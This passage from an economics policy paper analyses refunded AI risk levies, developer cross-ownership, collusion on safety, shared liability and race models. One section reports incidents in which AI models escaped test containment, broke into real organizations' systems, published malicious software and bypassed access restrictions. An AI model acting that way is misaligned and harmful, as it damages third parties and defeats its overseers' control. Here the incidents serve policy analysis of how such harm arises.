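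The analysis of token taxes in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) shows further problems with refunds. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. Irwin and colleagues expect a token tax to encourage developers to use fewer tokens for the same text, so a refund per token would encourage them to use more.

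Developers can also misreport their token counts, because customers see only the finished output. Irwin and colleagues would require the companies that rent out computing power to check the counts, first by testing the model from outside and, if other methods failed, by inspecting the system itself. These audits could catch invented tokens but not real tokens that nobody wanted. They are also less convincing for Google, which runs its own data centers and would have to audit itself.

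#### Sales, computing power and users

Revenue is harder to fake because someone has to pay. But developers trade heavily with one another. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If Google bought another $1 billion of AI services from Anthropic and Anthropic bought another $1 billion of computing power from Google, both could report higher sales without serving more outside customers.

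A regulator could prevent this by counting only sales to final users. Irwin and colleagues propose the same limit for their token tax, to avoid discouraging investment. The regulator would still have to decide whose output to count when a customer buys one company's model from another company. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces, for example, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

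Refunding in proportion to computing power, which Bornstein and Bedi use as their measure of output, would reward waste. A developer that answered the same questions with half the computation would lose half its refund. Counting users would avoid this, but a company such as Google could raise its count by adding its AI to products that people already use. Its Gemini app has 1 billion users, and someone who opened it once a month would count as much as someone who worked with it all day.

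Audited sales to final users seem the least bad measure of output. They would still favor developers that charge high prices and give no credit for free services.

### Stakes in rivals

A developer that owns part of a rival receives part of that rival's refund as well as its own. If it owns a fraction *b* of a rival with pool share *r*, its effective charge falls from *t*(1 − *s*) to

*t*(1 − *s* − *b* × *r*).

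When a developer owns a stake in a rival, and the developer's own systems do more harm, it pays more into the pool. This raises the rival's refund and the value of the developer's stake.

According to Anthropic's preliminary filing, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7% after the November 2026 public offering. If all of Google Cloud counts toward the pool, Google's stake in Anthropic adds 4.4 percentage points to its pool share and lowers its effective charge from 52% to 47% of *t*. If only a quarter counts, Google's own share of the pool is smaller and Anthropic's is larger, so the stake adds 6.9 points and lowers the charge from 81% to 74%.

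A stake in another developer matters most when the owner is small and the other developer is large. Amazon released its first open AI model, Ergo, in December 2026. If Amazon had 5% of the pool and Anthropic had 40%, Amazon's stake in Anthropic would raise its effective pool share to 10.9%.

This can happen even if neither company has any say in Anthropic's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mostly hold shares that have no vote but carry the same right to profits as ordinary shares. Google controls the safety of its own models and benefits from a larger refund to Anthropic whether or not its shares carry votes. A regulator who combined firms' shares of the pool only when one firm controls another would miss this effect.

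A shareholder with voting rights and a competing business might press Anthropic to consider that business's interests as well as its own. This is less likely because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust elects most of the board.

Google may have a financial stake in another competitor, the AI developer xAI. Mendzitzky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Google's Revenue Jumped 25%, but the Stock Plunged 10%*, reports that Google's parent company recorded a loss on SpaceX, which owns xAI. The loss implies that the parent company holds a stake in SpaceX, but how much that stake matters depends on its size.

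Outside investors can have the same conflict. An investor who owned an equal fraction of every developer would gain nothing when one of them reduced its levy payments, because total refunds would fall by the same amount. The investor would therefore prefer that no developer spend money on safety just to lower its levy payments.

### Agreeing to do less about safety

As in the laboratory games, developers that shared a full refund could save money by agreeing not to reduce their expected harm. Unequal shares can make such a pact harder to reach, but they would offer little protection here because every developer would still gain from one. With the abatement costs from the earlier examples and a charge of 4, Anthropic would gain 2.6 per unit of output and OpenAI 0.7 in the two-company pool based on revenue. In the invented pool of four, each developer would gain between 3.0 and 4.2.

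The small developers would be the most likely to cheat. The developer with 10% of the pool would keep the pact only if it valued next year's profit at least 68% as much as this year's. For the largest developer, the threshold is 40%. Most established companies would meet both thresholds. But developers whose shares can double in eight months may care less about what their rivals do next year, so a pact might be less stable than expected from these thresholds.

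Developers also have good reasons to talk to each other about safety, and those talks could hide a pact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most capable models on its own, only as part of an industry-wide effort. Developers would have to discuss such an effort, and in the same meetings they could agree on how little safety work each would do.

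American courts judge many agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, thinks genuine cooperation on safety would plausibly pass this test, and suggests writing an explicit exemption into law to remove any doubt. This is a legal argument, not a ruling by a court or competition authority. An exemption would be riskier alongside a refunded levy, because developers would then profit from agreeing on weak safety standards. It would have to protect agreements to do more about safety but not agreements to do less, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the two kinds apart.

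Even without a pact, the refund would discourage developers from helping one another. Suppose a developer discovers a technique that would lower every rival's expected harm by 1 per unit of output. If it shares the technique, its own refund falls by 0.9*t* per unit of its output if it produces 10% of the pool's output, and by 0.6*t* if it produces 40%. Swedish boiler operators had the same reason to keep their methods secret, but a technique that makes powerful AI systems safer could be far more valuable to the public than theirs were.

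### Making developers liable for one another

Friedman proposes an arrangement with nearly the opposite incentives. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to cover the rest. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a regulator might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. The proposal is based on American state guaranty funds, in which insurers pay the claims of an insurer that fails.

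Suppose the largest of the four developers has 40% of the pool and a 1% chance each year of causing $300 billion of damage, of which it could pay half. The second-largest has 35% of the pool, and the regulator considers the developers risky in proportion to their size. If the catastrophe happened, the second-largest would owe 35/60 of the unpaid $150 billion, or $87.5 billion. Helping its rival halve the chance of a catastrophe would save it about $440 million a year in expected payments. Under a fully refunded levy equal to expected harm, the same help would cost it $525 million a year in lost refunds, because its rival would pay less into the pool.

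Shared liability therefore gives developers a reason to watch one another and give away safety techniques. Friedman suggests they might sign agreements on safety practices and outside audits, or insure one another, as many large American law firms do.

Developers might take more risks if others had to pay for them. Friedman's main solution is to make the others pay only after the responsible company has used up everything it has. That company would have lost just as much without the scheme, so its incentives would not weaken. Letting it survive might sometimes be better, for instance if it were close to an important safety advance. The others' payments could then be loans that it had to repay.

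The proposed formula for riskiness seems a weaker part of the plan. Testing models more carefully would not change a developer's computing power, model size or revenue, so its share of the liability would stay the same. The scheme would also do little if courts rarely held developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges.

The developers might also run out of money. Friedman cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. OpenAI has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source cited by Forlini, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's funds at $131 billion. Either company's funds would just cover the damage from another Katrina, but their combined funds would cover less than 2% of the cost of a pandemic as costly as the last.

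Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, instead proposes that governments require the major developers to carry insurance against catastrophes. Trout favors a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its customers). It could inspect developers, refuse to cover careless ones and pay for safety research.

If a mutual split its losses by size, a developer with 10% of the mutual would bear only 10% of the insured losses it caused, while one with 40% would bear 40%. The smallest members would therefore have the least reason to be careful, which is the reverse of the refund's problem. Trout's insurer could avoid this by basing each developer's premium on its own risk, but it would then need the same estimates of expected harm as a levy.

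## Whether an AI risk levy should preserve the scale of output

Refunding a levy in proportion to output makes sense if harm grows with output and the industry would otherwise produce too little. Both assumptions are doubtful for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

### Harm from use and harm from capability

Some harm from AI grows with use. If one query in a million helps someone write malicious software, ten times as many queries will help ten times as many attackers. A developer can lower the harm per query with better filters, much as a boiler operator lowers emissions per megawatt-hour, so *m* × *q* describes this harm well.

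Other harm depends on how capable a model is, or arises while the developer is still training and testing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists separate precautions for research, for use by the company's own staff and for use by outsiders. Only the precautions for use by outsiders have much to do with sales.

Several of the year's most serious incidents involved models being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during exercises that required them to find hidden data by attacking a simulated network. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour.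 Another model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it identified the target as real and stopped.

Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it puts on released models, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. A model may therefore be more dangerous during testing, when it earns no revenue, than when customers are using it.

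OpenAI had similar trouble when models in an internal test got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges. On September 20, a research model in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), a monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and decided not to resume training this one. The model had posed a risk even though it never had any customers.

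The harm can even occur while another organization is running the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the test's scope and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. A regulator would have to decide whether Anthropic owed a levy on harm that began in a test run by a government body.

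Milder cases occurred both in tests and in ordinary work at Anthropic. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, but the effects were minimal.

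Anthropic then restricted its models' internet access during internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), and OpenAI restricted it during the training of its most capable models (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). These steps can reduce expected harm without changing what either company sells.

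### Why sales are a poor basis for the refund

Suppose two identical developers each sell $50 billion of AI services a year and cause $4 billion of expected harm. The levy equals the harm, and the regulator refunds it in proportion to sales. The table shows what happens if one developer sells another $10 billion, first when all its harm comes from use and then when $3 billion of the original $4 billion would occur regardless of its sales.

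| $ billion | All harm from use | A quarter of harm from use |
|---|---|---|
| Extra levy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Extra refund | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Net gain from the scheme | 0 | 0.27 |

When all harm comes from use, an average developer neither gains nor loses by expanding. When most of the harm is unrelated to sales, the developer gains $270 million by expanding, although the extra use does $200 million of harm. It gains because higher sales give it a larger share of the money both developers paid for harm unrelated to sales.

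The same rule penalizes precautions that reduce sales. If the developer delayed a release for more testing and lost $10 billion in sales, it would lose a net $330 million through the scheme, on top of the lost profit. It would have to reduce its other expected harm by $600 million to break even on the levy and refund. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some releases and offered some models to selected partners first. A refund based on sales would make both precautions more expensive.

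A new company training its first powerful model would pay the levy and get nothing back, because it would have no sales. Its payments would go to established developers. Basing the refund on the computing power used in training would help the newcomer, but it would also pay every developer to train larger models.

#### Estimating harm before a sale

A levy on known incidents would discourage developers from looking for them, because a developer that searched less would have fewer incidents to pay for. Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing about 141,000 test runs, and the two organizations it initially reached had not noticed the intrusions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) adds a fourth that the first review had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

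Capability is a possible substitute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. The company already uses capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

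But OpenAI made that assessment itself. If a levy jumped at the threshold, a developer would have a reason to conclude that its model fell just short, as European cement companies had a reason to produce just enough clinker. A charge that rose smoothly with capability would avoid the jump, but the regulator would still need an independent measure of capability.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to document why a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, is safe enough to continue. An outside auditor could also use these documents to estimate the harm expected from training, although the developer would still know much more than the auditor.

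### The case for keeping output up

People buy AI services that are worth more to them than the price, so a levy that raises prices also prevents some valuable use. Output may already be too low even without a levy. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes AI as having high fixed costs and a marginal cost close to zero. To recover the cost of training, a developer has to charge more for a query than the query costs to serve, so some customers who would pay the cost of serving them will not pay the price.

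Whether this justifies a subsidy depends on how the margin compares with the harm. Suppose a query costs 1 cent to serve and sells for 3 cents, and the developer keeps its 2-cent margin and passes on any charges in full. If a query does 2 cents of harm, the price already equals its full cost to society. A 2-cent levy with a 2-cent rebate would keep the price there while rewarding the developer for making queries safer. If a query does 5 cents of harm, the best rebate is still 2 cents, and refunding the whole levy would return two and a half times that amount.

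To tell whether such a margin exists, the regulator would need to know the gap between the price and the cost of serving one more query, excluding training costs. A large pool share does not show that the margin exists, and neither does rapid sales growth, which can happen with wide or narrow margins.

#### Developers outside the levy

Leakage could be a stronger argument for preserving output. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move computation to places with lower taxes, and that a tax may make a country less competitive. Customers can also move. Suppose developers under a plain levy lose 100 uses that each cause 2 units of harm, and 60 of those uses shift to developers outside the levy, whose models cause 4 units of harm per use. Harm from these uses then rises from 200 to 240. If the outside models were as safe as the levied ones, it would fall to 120.

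A government could charge foreign developers on their sales to its residents, much as a border tax charges importers. This would not work well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because there may be no sale to charge. A rebate could then help by keeping customers with the safer developers.

This argument applies to harm from use. If the danger comes mainly from the world's most capable model, whether an outside developer can take the lead matters more than how many customers it gains. Customers who move to a developer well behind the leaders do not make the leading model more dangerous, although their money may help that developer catch up.

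### How rivalry can push development too fast

A competitive AI industry may also have the opposite problem from a cartel that holds back output. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2016 that developers who want to finish first will sacrifice safety for speed. In their model, each developer decides about safety only once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two developers who can speed up or slow down at any time and respond to each other.

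Each developer in this model chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. Safety, which can mean technical research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the developers' maximum. There is no danger until the more capable developer gets ahead of safety. After that, both developers face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk lasts until safety catches up, even if development stops, because the AI model that got ahead still exists.

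A developer's profit grows at a rate *α* when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at a rate *β* when its rival does. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so both developers profit if they advance together.

Suppose *α* is 0.5 a year, *β* is 0.3 and *g* is half the maximum speed, and that the risk of disaster beyond the safety threshold is constant, at a rate *λ*. (A rate of 0.10 means a chance of about 9.5% over a year, and 0.25 means about 22%.) Both developers start exactly at the threshold.

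If both race, their profits grow at 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow at half that rate and there is no risk. Racing together therefore adds 0.1 to growth, in exchange for a risk of *λ*. In general, developers prefer racing together to pacing together if

*λ* < (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

Below this level, 0.1 in the example, no agreement to keep pace can last. Either developer can race on its own and do at least as well as if both had raced.

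At higher levels of risk, both developers would be better off if both held back, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Suppose one developer is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If it slows to the speed of safety, it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.25 a year, and avoids the risk only while it stays ahead. Slowing down leaves it better off if *λ* is above 0.25. When *λ* is between 0.1 and 0.25, each developer races if it expects the other always to race, but both can also end up keeping pace with safety.

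With a risk of 0.15 and future profits discounted at 25% a year, keeping pace is worth about 6.7 times the current year's profit to each developer, compared with 5 times for racing. But a developer can't get the better result just by slowing down, because a rival who keeps racing will soon take the lead and bring back the danger.

When one developer is ahead, the cooperative outcome requires it to wait while its rival races to catch up. Both then advance with safety. If the leader is far beyond the threshold, it may keep racing, because waiting for safety would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

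Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress on safety favors restraint. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two critical levels of risk fall from 0.10 to 0.04 and from 0.25 to 0.10. A risk of 0.15 would then rule out an equilibrium in which both developers always race. Patience also favors restraint if the risk grows as developers get further ahead of safety, because patient developers care more about the high risks later in the race.

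Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If developers can hide their progress until they release a model, a cheater can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example, at a risk of 0.15, restraint can hold if that response is delayed by up to about 2.4 years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

In the model, developers care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the public's losses, or had to pay for them, restraint would be easier to sustain. Real developers may also disagree about the size of *λ*, which nobody has measured.

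#### When shared danger has no effect

Tan's model, first posted in December 2025, leads to a bleaker result. Two players race to deploy a general AI system worth *V*. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and wins the prize if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If the system is unsafe, both players lose *D*. In a winner-takes-all race, the leader expects

*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both players, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. A player deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

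Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. A player will deploy if the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment is profitable on average only if the prize exceeds 37.5. If the prize is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20, so both try to lead.

The race gets worse when a player trusts itself more than its rival. If a player thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, and a disaster would mean a loss of 100, it expects to lose 30 by letting the rival deploy first. It would therefore rather deploy first even if the prize were almost worthless. A larger possible disaster gives such a player more reason to hurry.

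The models differ mainly in whether holding back can prevent a disaster. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that the follower's waiting doesn't make the result safer. If waiting gave the leader time to raise the chance of a safe system from 80% to 90%, the follower would expect to lose only 10, and waiting would be better than leading. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival may respond to restraint with restraint, and the danger falls when the leading developer stops.

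The pauses of 2026 fit Fudenberg and Koh's model slightly better, since companies did slow down while competing. But they are weak evidence, because OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks and followed its own security failure, and Axios notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Publicly supporting a slowdown also carries legal risks, and TechSpot reports that the companies' calls to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

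### What a refund adds to a race

Neither model includes a refunded levy, but their formulas allow a rough calculation. Suppose a levy takes a percentage of each developer's profit, and the percentage rises with capability. Suppose also that this lowers *α*, the reward for developing at full speed, from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model.

If the regulator refunds the money to two equal developers, each gets back half of the extra levy it pays, so *α* falls only to 0.45. Each also gets half of the extra levy its rival pays, so *β*, the loss from the rival's progress, falls from 0.3 to 0.25.

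| | No levy | Plain levy | Refunded levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for own progress, *α* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Loss from rival's progress, *β* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Risk below which restraint can't last | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Risk above which constant racing can't last | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.225 |
| Longest delay that restraint can survive at a risk of 0.15 | 2.4 years | 4.6 years | 3.0 years |

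Developers that race together under a refunded levy pay more but get it all back, so the levy has no effect on the choice between racing together and holding back together. The levy keeps half its effect on a developer acting alone, which follows from the usual factor of 1 − *s* for a firm with a share *s* of the pool, here one half.

The result is worse if part of the levy does not depend on sales but the refund does. A developer that gets ahead then wins customers and therefore a larger share of its rival's payments. If such a levy cost each developer 20% of its profit, and rose with capability as before, *α* would be about 0.53 for two level developers. Constant racing would remain stable up to a risk of about 0.265, which is higher than without a levy.

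A refund would weaken a levy even more in Tan's winner-takes-all race, because the winner would have all the output and so receive the whole refund. Without a refund, a levy of 40 on the player that deploys, which equals both players' expected losses, would raise the prize needed for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment would be worthwhile for the two players together. With the refund, the winner's net charge would be zero, and the prize needed for deployment would return to 12.5.

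The refund does reward caution in one way, because a developer that makes its models safer before competing for customers raises its rival's costs. But in the earlier two-stage game, this incentive raised the effective charge only from a half to nine-sixteenths of the official charge.

### Other uses for the revenue

The government could keep the money instead of refunding it. Developers would then face the full charge, and the levy would reduce the reward for getting ahead. A plain levy works best when most harm comes from capability, leakage is small and margins are narrow. Its main drawbacks are that users lose benefits and some customers move to developers outside the levy.

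A plain levy may also be politically easier for AI than it was for Swedish boilers. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while other laws often need a larger one. They add that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have supported sharing the gains from AI through taxes or a public fund. Someone who supports redistribution may still oppose a charge for risk, but OpenAI's policy paper also calls for government interventions that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capability.

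When the harm comes from use, a fixed rebate is suitable if the regulator has good evidence of wide margins or leakage, because it leaves the full charge in place. In the race example, a rebate that added the same percentage to every developer's profit would leave the critical levels of risk at 0.05 and 0.20, as under the plain levy, because it would raise the profits from racing and restraint by the same proportion. A rebate per sale could still favor racing if more capable models won more customers and the levy took a growing share of the margin.

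Spending the revenue on safety research keeps the plain levy's incentives and might also speed up progress on safety. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the critical levels under the plain levy would fall from 0.05 and 0.20 to 0.04 and 0.16. Research is the most attractive use of the money if it is short of funds and more spending would produce results quickly.

Fudenberg and Koh take the speed at which safety advances as given, however, so their model can't be used to estimate how much money it would take to speed it up. They also find that when the risk rises steadily with the developers' distance beyond the threshold, constant racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the developers can. Public money might fund research that developers would have paid for themselves. If they received it in proportion to their sales, it would amount to an output refund.

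Some of the revenue could pay for oversight instead. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with companies for AI experts and that many forms of oversight lack funds. Evaluators with access to unreleased models would help the regulator estimate harm and would limit how long developers could hide a lead.

Tan considers sharing the prize. In the numerical example, the follower would have to receive 40% of it to remove the incentive to deploy too early. Levy revenue could help fund this payment, but the developer that came second would have to receive more of the money, whereas an output refund gives more to the one with the most sales.

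A regulator could also treat the two kinds of harm separately. In the example of two developers with $50 billion of sales each, it could charge each developer for all its expected harm but pay a fixed rebate of 2 cents per dollar of sales, matching the harm from use. An extra $10 billion of sales would add $200 million to a developer's levy and $200 million to its rebate. Delaying a release would reduce the levy and the rebate by the same amount, so the scheme would no longer penalize caution. The $6 billion a year left after the rebates would be available for research and oversight.
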